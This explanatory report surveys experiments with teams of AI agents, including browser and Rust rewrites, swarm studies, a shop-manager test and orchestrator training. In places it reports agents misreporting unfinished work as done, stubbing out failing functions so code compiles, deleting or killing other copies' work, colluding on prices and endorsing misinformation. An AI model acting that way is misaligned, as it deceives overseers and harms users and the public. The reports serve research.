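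In the first real team, all agents had equal roles. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, locked the file, claimed a task and updated the file. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed until they produced only as much as two or three.

Carlini's 16 copies also used locks, but had much less trouble than Cursor's agents, which all had to wait for the same file. Each of Carlini's locks covered one task, so a forgotten lock blocked only that task. Git enforced the locks.

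Lin next let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if another agent had changed the file in the meantime. This reduced the waiting, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish. The compiler project may have avoided this because a failing test gave each copy a definite problem to solve.

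Separate roles worked better. A planner wrote the plan, an executor oversaw the work and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to continue. This solved many of the coordination problems, but every round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change until the round ended. Lin then removed the judge and let the executor do the planning as well. With so many duties, the executor stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and claimed that the work was finished when it was not.

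In the final design, a main planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to another planner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it reports its results and any problems or doubts to its planner, which can then change its plan.

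Lin also removed an agent that checked and combined all the changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors caused similar delays, because one small mistake could stop all work while many agents tried to fix it. Lin therefore allowed a small, steady number of errors and recommends a cleanup before release. At its peak, the system saved about 1,000 changes per hour, and nobody had to intervene once it was running.

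People still wrote the instructions, and flaws in those instructions affected the browser. When Lin asked the agents to implement the official web standards, they spent time on obscure features that few sites use. They gave too little attention to speed until the instructions and enforced time limits required it. Lin blames the specification for an early version whose architecture could not grow into a full browser. The agents also used existing code libraries for parts they were supposed to write themselves, until the instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries.

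Lin said almost all of the code was runnable, but Cursor expected flaws and never meant the browser for outside use. Neither post gives a test score, so the number of lines and changes mostly shows how much the agents wrote. A later run is better evidence of coherence. The agents reorganised the whole codebase, which left it badly broken, but they had it working again within a few days.

The choice of model mattered here too. Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed on long tasks better than Opus 4.5 and planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which was trained specifically for coding.

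### Moving Bun to another language

A larger project from May 2026 produced software that people now use. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the work took 11 days. Up to 64 copies ran at once, many of them using an early version of Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) quotes an estimated cost of about $165,000 at normal prices. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, did not have to pay because Anthropic owns it.

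Sumner made the main decisions before the copies wrote any code. The copies would translate the whole program at once and keep its structure, even where this produced awkward Rust. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other copies. Sumner then tested the process on three of the 1,448 files.

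For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two reviewed it and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught serious memory errors in code that compiled without errors. The translated program at first produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which gave 64 copies a ready list of tasks.

The copies interfered with each other here as well. Minutes after the full translation began, some used Git commands that removed other copies' unfinished work, and Sumner forbade those commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, copies replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within hours. Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days and usually corrected the process instead of the code.

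Bun already had tests with about a million checks, written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Rust version. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026, and hardly anybody noticed.

Bun is better evidence of useful work than the compiler or the browser, but weaker evidence about planning, because the old program already specified almost everything the new one should do. The people who built Bun and its tests over several years had thus supplied both a very detailed plan and a good verifier.

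### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the largest of these teams, with 1,000 agents, produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools and a shared database. Dozens of agents, using a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, had completed the first such proof in September 2026.

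Writing out the whole proof in this form is an enormous job, but mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, so the agents could build on a known argument. A program could also reject faulty steps. The larger team repeated a result that a much smaller one had already achieved, so we can't tell from it what the extra agents made possible.

### Does a better scaffold lengthen the time horizon?

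None of these projects had a control run, so we can't tell how much the scaffold added to the model. METR (2026) tested this on its usual tasks by comparing two commercial scaffolds with two of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe is a small hierarchy. Before every action, one instance gives advice, several propose actions and several others rate the proposals.

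Opus 4.5 had practically the same time horizon with Claude Code as with ReAct. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 also seemed to do better with Triframe than with ReAct, while Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct. Whether a hierarchy helps may therefore depend on the model.

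METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens in a further test, and the time horizon barely changed. But the commercial scaffolds are meant mainly for working with a person who checks in regularly, and METR's versions of them had some minor problems. The results are also too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent practical progress came from Claude Code and Codex rather than better models, and that METR missed it by using its own scaffold. METR pointed out in the comments that it had tested both, but agreed that it has too few long tasks.

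That shortage makes the method unsuitable for projects that last weeks. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* shows how uncertain such figures can be. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted attempts with suspicious behaviour as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

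### Subagents on projects of different sizes

Another way to test whether a hierarchy helps with longer work is to compare projects of different sizes. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three coding products on 354 tasks, once with subagents and once without, under the same time limit. The table goes from the smallest projects to the largest and shows the share of tasks the products solved completely, first without subagents and then with them.

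| Tasks | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 5) | Kimi Code (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (single repairs) | 71.0% → 71.0% | 83.0% → 59.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% |
| RepoZero (translating code) | 40.0% → 40.7% | 42.7% → 26.7% | 37.3% → 38.7% |
| NL2Repo (building a library) | 34.6% → 57.7% | 57.7% → 65.4% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| LoopsBench (a series of dependent changes) | 21.4% → 25.0% | 7.1% → 21.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

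With subagents, all three products also passed more individual tests on LoopsBench, by 4.3 percentage points on average, but on RepoZero they passed 8.3 points fewer. This fits the idea that a hierarchy helps more as projects grow, but the sample includes only 28 LoopsBench tasks, and Claude Code's large gain there was from two solved tasks to six. The teams also used more tokens on those tasks, from 1.4 times as many with Claude Code to 4.5 times as many with Codex.

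Subagents seldom saved time, and runs with them took longer on average for all three products. Kimi Code, for example, had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for biological data. After 17.5 minutes, it gave the tool's 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Only two reported back before the deadline. The main agent never combined or tested the work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

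Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with subagents enabled and found coordination problems in 650. The most common problem was that agents wrote to the same files or overwrote each other's results, as the 16 Claudes had done with the Linux kernel.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested which work a lead agent should delegate to workers. On ProgramBench, teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The best use of workers was to explore the original program before the lead wrote any code. A lead that delegated only this exploration did as well as one that also delegated writing and testing, and it cost half as much.

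The explorers could also be weaker models. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead, replacing Sol explorers with the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna kept 47.5% of the team's gain for 13.9% of its extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone. Using more than four workers to write or test code brought little further benefit, partly because the lead had more pieces to join.

But these teams gained most on easy tasks, whereas Lyu and colleagues found the largest gains on hard tasks from the same benchmark. The studies used different scaffolds and model settings, so the cause of the discrepancy is uncertain. If the gains come mainly on easy tasks, a hierarchy makes agents more reliable at work they can nearly do already but does little to help them complete longer projects.

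## Swarms of one model: repeated choices, unshared facts and a manager of the same kind

The copies that wrote the compiler and the browser had tests or planners to keep them on separate work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which copies of one Claude model mostly had to organise themselves.

### Forty-five agents searching for vulnerabilities

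In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, other agents searched independently, each in a part of the code chosen in advance.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. But roughly half of the swarm's findings were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the swarm found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Much of the swarm's advantage therefore came from its freedom to search wherever bugs were easiest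 to find, and independent agents could be given the same freedom.

The swarm also found more than half of the independent agents' vulnerabilities (12 of 21), so the independent search added only nine to the swarm's 266. The swarm found new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so another 6.5 million tokens would probably have added about 64 to its total. Anthropic nevertheless calls the two methods largely complementary, because only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches.

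The swarm's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, which a fixed split of the code would not have encouraged. The model seems to have mattered a lot too. A swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 vulnerabilities, although it may have used a different number of tokens.

### Eighty agents building a game

Anthropic tested cooperation on interdependent work by having swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. Another listed the teams, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

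The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad in every case. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, had incomprehensible interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic concludes that models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. A chief executive, as another copy of the same model, probably shares that poor taste, which may be why it didn't help. The compiler project had tests that exposed most mistakes, but it is hard to write a test for whether a game is fun.

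Anthropic also measured how the agents worked together. To change the shared code, an agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the main version. The first measure was the share of pull requests that the swarm had merged by the end.

The second measure is code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, this is the proportion that other agents wrote. The agent's score is the average over its files, weighted by its own share of each file. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.18. An agent that wrote 20% of each of five files scores 0.8. Because of the weighting, a small correction to someone else's file hardly raises the score. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each swarm.

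The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, many of which conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its changes while also doing a meaningful amount of work on shared files. Neither the share of changes merged nor the amount of work on shared files depends on the game's quality, and Sonnet 5's better teamwork did not produce a good game.

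### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a Git branch (a separate line of work) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build impressive things, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

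Copies of a model share their weights, so copies with the same context give each possible next token the same probability and differ only in the random choice of tokens. If one branch name has a probability of 60%, about 18 of 30 copies will choose it without communicating. People given the same instructions would vary more because their experience and habits differ.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one situation out of ten. If 30 agents err independently, about three make the mistake each time, and the other 27 may be able to correct it. If 30 copies always err together, the average number of mistakes is the same, but none of them makes the mistake in nine situations out of ten, and in the tenth all 30 do, so no copy is left to notice it.

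Some choices do harm only when many agents make them. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. Agents also settled on the same strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but everyone loses if all defect, and they all defected at the same time.

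Similar behaviour can also benefit the agents at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a direct channel, they matched prices to the penny by using a public list of offers.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. Shared habits can be useful, as in the compiler project, where every copy could already work from the standard design. Shared habits are a bigger problem when a task needs a range of ideas, or when one copy is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

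### Facts that only one agent has

When subagents read different parts of a long text, each learns something the others don't know. Psychologists devised the hidden-profile test to find out whether human groups can combine such facts, and researchers now use it on language models.

Suppose four agents must choose between two houses. They all know that house A is larger, cheaper and closer to the station, and that house B has a new kitchen. Each agent also knows of one fault in house A that the others don't: a cracked foundation, a leaking roof, a cellar that floods, or a motorway planned next door. If each advantage adds a point and each fault subtracts one, every agent scores house A at 2 and house B at 1. With all the facts, house A has three advantages and four faults, so it scores −1 and house B is the better choice. The group will discover this only if the agents mention the faults they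 know about and take each other's information seriously.

Anthropic ran 400 discussions of this kind per model, in groups of four agents, on decisions such as hiring, investment and buying property. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If a tie counts as a failure, four agents voting at random would reach the right majority 31% of the time (5 cases in 16). Groups of most models therefore did about as well as random voters, or worse, even though their members together had all the facts they needed.

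*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) examines where the process fails. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The researchers then tried different ways of running the discussion on 18 of the tasks.

| How the discussion worked | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
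|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchanged facts and objections, then decided | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent first disclosed everything it knew | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they didn't share them. In a smaller test on three tasks, asking them to share everything raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 46.7%. Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the two group sizes were given different tasks.

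A scaffold can avoid much of this loss by making every subagent report all its findings to the orchestrator, as long as the reports fit in the orchestrator's context window. Short summaries bring the problem back, because a subagent can't predict which of its facts will be decisive.

But agents should not believe every report. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources. One source sometimes lied, but the reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Telling agents to be more sceptical might help in this test, but it could make them ignore the one agent with the decisive fact in a hidden-profile task.

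### A shopkeeper and its manager

A team may need a manager to decide whose instructions take priority. When Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in three different languages, they obstructed one another, including by shutting down each other's processes. Even so, 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) gave several simulated users an agent each, and the groups did worse than when one agent served everyone. Designating a leader and setting clear priorities improved the results when the agents shared a budget.

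Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a test of an AI manager in a real business. Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling goods at a loss. For the second phase, the companies added a manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius. Seymour Cash set sales targets, received reports from Claudius and decided whether to grant requests to give customers special treatment.

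After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of the item. Some of the leniency had apparently moved from discounts, which the manager was supposed to stop, to refunds.

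Anthropic says the shop may have become profitable in spite of the manager, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots. For example, an employee had to tell both agents that a contract to fix the price of onions in advance would break a 1958 US law. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders describe how the manager stopped being strict. Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, the manager would allow an exception, and after more discussion the two would end up with the same view. One founder, Lukas Petersson, suspects that after hours of conversation their contexts contained mostly each other's messages, and both went back to acting like the helpful assistants they had been in training.

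Other changes seem to have helped more. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer, and it could always see what the shop had paid for each item. A third agent took over custom clothing and other merchandise, a clearly separate job, and made a profit on many products. But Anthropic also switched to newer models and improved the prompts, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

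The manager has since become more useful. According to Andon Labs, agents running on a later Sonnet model divide the work well, with the manager handling new projects and Claudius the daily requests. They still have accidents. Claudius once completed a purchase before reading the manager's message telling it not to.

### Keeping to a plan across a team

When a manager divides up a task, part of the task's purpose can be lost. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single copies of Claude Opus 4.1 with teams of copies on 12 tasks. One task was to build a news recommender that attracts as many views as possible. In the data, false articles tended to get more views.

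In 30 of 50 runs, the single agent combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. In the team version, a manager divided the task among coding agents, which approved each other's work. In 37 of 50 runs, the team relied on a model's predictions without explicit safeguards. The team's systems attracted more views on average than the single agent's but also recommended more misinformation.

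Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the work was divided. An agent with a narrow task tends to ignore any requirement that the manager leaves out of its instructions. The reviews often failed to correct this. In one run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved another agent's proposal to maximise misinformation.

Over all 12 tasks, the teams did better on business goals but adhered less closely to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. With the newer Opus 4.5, this gap in behaviour nearly disappeared on the ten consulting tasks and the hospital task but stayed the same on the news task. A better model can therefore help a team remember requirements that nobody repeats, but not reliably. Tests with GPT models showed a gap in only some cases.

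*Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested planning over a longer period by simulating a year at a software company. The company's 15 agents (a boss, managers and workers) all ran on the same model. They turned yearly goals into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans and revised the plans as results came in. Another model then wrote a checklist for each monthly and weekly plan and used the agents' records to estimate how much of it they had completed.

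With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the company completed 82% of the monthly items on time and 93% eventually. With the weaker GLM-4-Flash, it completed 58% of the weekly items on time and 68% eventually, and its monthly plans were too poorly structured to assess. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is preserving the original goal as the agents divide and revise the plan. The completion rates measure whether the agents followed their plans, not whether the plans were good, and they depend on the agents' own records. The models were also old by 2026 standards.

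*OrgAgent* (2026) gives more favourable results for hierarchy. On reasoning tests, teams organised like a company generally did better than single agents and teams without a hierarchy, especially when the questions were about texts. Answering such questions requires much less long-term planning than running a company.

The 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is probably the best evidence that a model can manage copies of itself. Martin describes a team in which one lead divided the work among 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The team finished in 28.7 hours, while the earlier team of dozens had needed 11 days and three times as many output tokens. The earlier team also had a researcher's guidance and a special platform that tracked which statements still needed proofs, while the larger team had neither. Without the platform, the earlier team's agents had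 lost track of the project.

But people supplied the overall plan. They gave the team a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of them intermediate steps, along with a one-sentence outline of the classical proof, the definitions and 47 results from the earlier project. Lean checked the proofs, and the scaffold reminded the lead 19 times how much time remained and encouraged it to continue. It isn't clear how much the lead contributed, because there is no comparable run without a lead and the new team also had a newer model.

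### Averaging several runs

Several copies might still make a system's behaviour more consistent, even if they don't improve its plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, such as a preference for a particular wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, incoherence increased as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

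This is consistent with the finding that copies make the same choices, because the copies in Anthropic's swarms started with nearly identical contexts. On a long task, small differences between early steps lead to different contexts, so later steps can vary much more.

Averaging E independent runs divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. With invented starting values, the effect looks like this:

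| Runs averaged | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.160 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 43% |
| 32 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.044 | 9% |

Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern on the GPQA science questions by averaging the probabilities that o4-mini gave each answer across up to 32 runs.

They did not test averaging on long tasks, where it is much harder to use. A scaffold can average the probabilities of four answers, but it can't average two half-finished programs or take back an email that an agent has sent. It can have several copies judge each action before the agent takes it, as METR's Triframe does, but this may only make the agent follow a bad plan more consistently. If a project is easy to restart, as many software projects are, a developer can run the whole project several times, provided a verifier can pick out the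 best result.

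## Models trained to direct copies of themselves

Prompts and scaffolds coordinated most of the teams described so far. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi chatbot, trained a model to do the coordinating. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a mode called Agent Swarm, in which the model decides when to start subagents, how many to start and what to tell them. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single agent. But a single agent that discarded its context whenever the context grew too long scored 74.9%, so most of the improvement was possible without a team.

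### How Moonshot trained the orchestrator

The orchestrator can search the web, browse and run code. It also has one tool that creates a subagent, with a name and instructions that the orchestrator writes, and another that gives a subagent a task. Several subagents can work at the same time, and each returns a single message when it finishes.

Moonshot trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

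Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, which Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares to a football team in which only the coach learns. The subagents were earlier versions of the model, and their weights stayed fixed. Moonshot used small subagents first and larger ones later, which made training more efficient.

Moonshot chose training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit, such as searching many unrelated sources or downloading large numbers of files. None of the tasks included an instruction to use subagents.

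### Rewarding delegation without rewarding waste

The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. On its own, it could train the orchestrator to stop delegating. Suppose that early in training the model succeeds on 40% of tasks alone but only 25% with subagents, because its instructions to them are still poor. Training would then make it delegate less, and it would never get enough practice to reach the 60% success rate that good delegation allows. Moonshot calls this failure "serial collapse". To prevent it, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents.

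An orchestrator could exploit that reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot therefore added r_finish, which depends on how many of their assigned subtasks the subagents complete. Easy but pointless subtasks might still earn both rewards. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the result counted. Accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel both rose during training.

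### The longest chain of steps

Moonshot also limited how long a run could take, using a measure it calls critical steps. It divides a run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents, and the stage lasts until the slowest of them finishes. If the orchestrator takes mₜ steps in stage t and subagent i takes sₜᵢ, then

critical steps = Σₜ (mₜ + maxᵢ sₜᵢ)

Suppose the task is to find the opening years of 40 museums, and each museum takes five steps. The orchestrator needs one step to start the subagents and one to write the answer.

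| Division of the work | Subagents' total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 subagents with 4 museums each | 200 | 22 |
| 10 subagents, one with 31 museums and the rest with 1 each | 200 | 157 |
| 40 subagents with 1 museum each | 200 | 7 |
| 80 subagents, two for each museum | 400 | 7 |

A single agent would need 201 steps. The limit encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly, since one overloaded subagent delays the whole task. It does not encourage saving money, because the last two rows have the same number of critical steps although one costs about twice as much.

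### Scores and running times

The swarm's lead on BrowseComp depends on how the single agent handles a full context. The table includes K2.5's successors, K2.6 and K3.

| Model | One agent | One agent that clears its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| K2.6 | – | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| K3 | 90.4% | – | – |

With K2.5, the swarm scored 3.5 points higher than a single agent that clears its context, but their budgets were not equal. The orchestrator could take only 15 steps, while each subagent could take up to 100, so ten subagents could take 1,000 steps in total.

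On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. The score, item-level F1, combines the share of required items the system found with the share of its items that were correct. Moonshot counted a task as failed if the single agent ran out of context. Outside BrowseComp, the swarm's largest lead over a single agent with no context clearing was on Moonshot's own test, where it scored 58.3% to the single agent's 41.6%. Moonshot designed that test's tasks to suit parallel work, and they included reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

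The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as quickly as the single agent. When the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 units, and the swarm's from about 0.6 to 1.6. Kimi's launch post gives the same range of 3 to 4.5 for critical steps, so these figures may reflect step counts more than elapsed time. The post also reports that the swarm cut total running time by 80% in internal tests.

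All these comparisons are between a swarm and a single agent. To measure what the training contributed, Moonshot would have to compare the model before and after its training as an orchestrator, with the same tools both times. The single agent seems to run on the same final weights as the orchestrator, so the training may have changed its performance too. The gap between the two understates the benefit of training if learning to divide tasks also made the model better at planning its own work, and overstates it if the training made the model worse at working alone.

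One demonstration also raises doubts about how freely the orchestrator decides. A user asked for a web page based on 32 videos of a computer game, about 40 gigabytes in all. The orchestrator started 32 subagents, one per video, and collected their notes. But its written reasoning cites an instruction file that told it to use parallel subagents for any video over 25 megabytes, so the main decision was not its own.

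### What changed in K2.6 and K3

K2.6 can run up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, compared with 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5. Moonshot has not disclosed how it changed the training. According to Kimi, K2.6 also has a feature called Claw Groups that lets people and agents running other models join the swarm. K2.6 assigns tasks based on each member's skills and tools, and reassigns a task if an agent fails or stalls.

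With K2.6, the swarm scored 3.1 points higher than a single agent that clears its context, a slightly smaller lead than before. But the single agent now made fewer mistakes, so the swarm removed a slightly larger share of them, 18% compared with 14%. These results show little sign that the higher limits made the swarm much more useful on BrowseComp, although a typical question may need far fewer than 100 subagents.

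A single agent running K3, released in July 2026, outscored K2.6's swarm on BrowseComp. Kimi (2026) reports that the agent scored 90.4% with a context window of a million tokens and without clearing its context. K3 is also a much larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters compared with about 1 trillion in K2.5, so the longer window explains only part of the improvement. Moonshot still offers the swarm through Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, with K3 and up to 300 subagents. It remains useful when speed matters or the material exceeds a million tokens.

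### Which copy earned the reward

Moonshot froze the subagents mainly because of the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out whose actions earned a shared reward. Suppose an orchestrator sends four subagents to study a company's finances. Three do excellent work, but the fourth misreads the company's debts and the final report is wrong. If every copy receives the same low reward, training discourages the three good searches and the orchestrator's sensible plan along with the mistake. Training can also reinforce a mistake if the report happens to be right despite it.

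The problem gets worse as the team grows. Suppose a team has n agents, each does its part correctly with probability q, independently of the others, and the team succeeds only if all of them do. If one agent makes a mistake, the team fails. If that agent is right, the team succeeds with probability

qⁿ⁻¹

For q = 0.9, this is 39% in a team of ten and 0.6% in a team of fifty. In the larger team, good work by one agent almost never affects the reward, so training would need a very large number of attempts to learn from it. Partial marks help because each correct part raises the reward a little.

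When the subagents are frozen, only the orchestrator is trained, and the subagents' reports are treated like results from a search engine. This solves only part of the problem of assigning credit. In Moonshot's method, every token the orchestrator writes in one attempt gets the same credit, which is the attempt's reward minus the average for that task. A good division of the work therefore gets the same credit as a careless final summary in the same attempt. Separating their effects takes many attempts in which one occurs without the other.

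Freezing the subagents also prevents them from learning what the orchestrator needs from them. Agents in the hidden-profile tests often failed to mention decisive facts. An orchestrator trained alone can learn to ask for such facts, but training all the copies together might also teach the subagents to volunteer them. A developer could then estimate each copy's contribution by repeating a run with that copy's report replaced and comparing the rewards, but this needs extra runs for every copy.

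As of spring 2026, no company is publicly known to have trained a large commercial team this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found only one industrial system whose developer had openly described training its orchestrator by reinforcement learning. That system, Kimi K2.5, kept its subagents frozen. Other companies may be doing similar training without publishing it.

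Yang, Srebro and Li trained small recursive models in a way that comes close to joint training, because the same weights run both the instance that delegates a subproblem and the instance that solves it. But the model they trained on logic puzzles learned a search method that people had chosen, so it did not have to use a team reward to discover how to divide the work.

### A small model that directs larger ones

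*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model from the Japanese company Sakana AI that directs larger ones, whereas the directing model is usually the larger one. The Conductor learned through reinforcement learning to write a subtask for each worker and to decide how the workers collaborate, for example whether one sees another's answer.

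Sakana's workers, like Moonshot's, do not learn. When workers are commercial models, only the companies that own them can retrain them, so training the orchestrator may be the only option. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on expensive models. The Conductor suggests that a model can learn to direct others without being able to do their work. It is not an example of weak copies becoming capable by joining together, because most of the ability comes from the workers.

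Without such training, a weaker model may struggle even with a simple version of the job. *SwarmResearch* (2026), which presents a system for open-ended programming problems, tested an orchestrator that could choose which earlier solution the next subagent should try to improve, but could not write instructions or suggest ideas. Minimax-M2.5, the model used for the subagents, struggled in this role, so the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced it as orchestrator. The tasks differ from Sakana's, but the contrast fits the studies of planners and searchers, in which a weak planner limited the whole team.

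### Epoch AI's forecast

In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that teams with hand-written roles would give way to models trained to coordinate. It compared those roles to the phrase "let's think step by step", which users added to prompts to make models reason until better training made it unnecessary. It also argued that companies would spend some of their growing computing budgets on training copies to work together. An agent that has seen the task is also better placed to choose the number and type of subagents than an engineer who has to decide in advance.

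Epoch AI expected major announcements of such training within a year or two, and Moonshot published K2.5 less than six months later. The idea had a similar origin at Moonshot. According to Kimi, a team member had written 100 lines of rules to automate the collection of stock-market news and realised, "I'm hand-writing a multi-agent system."

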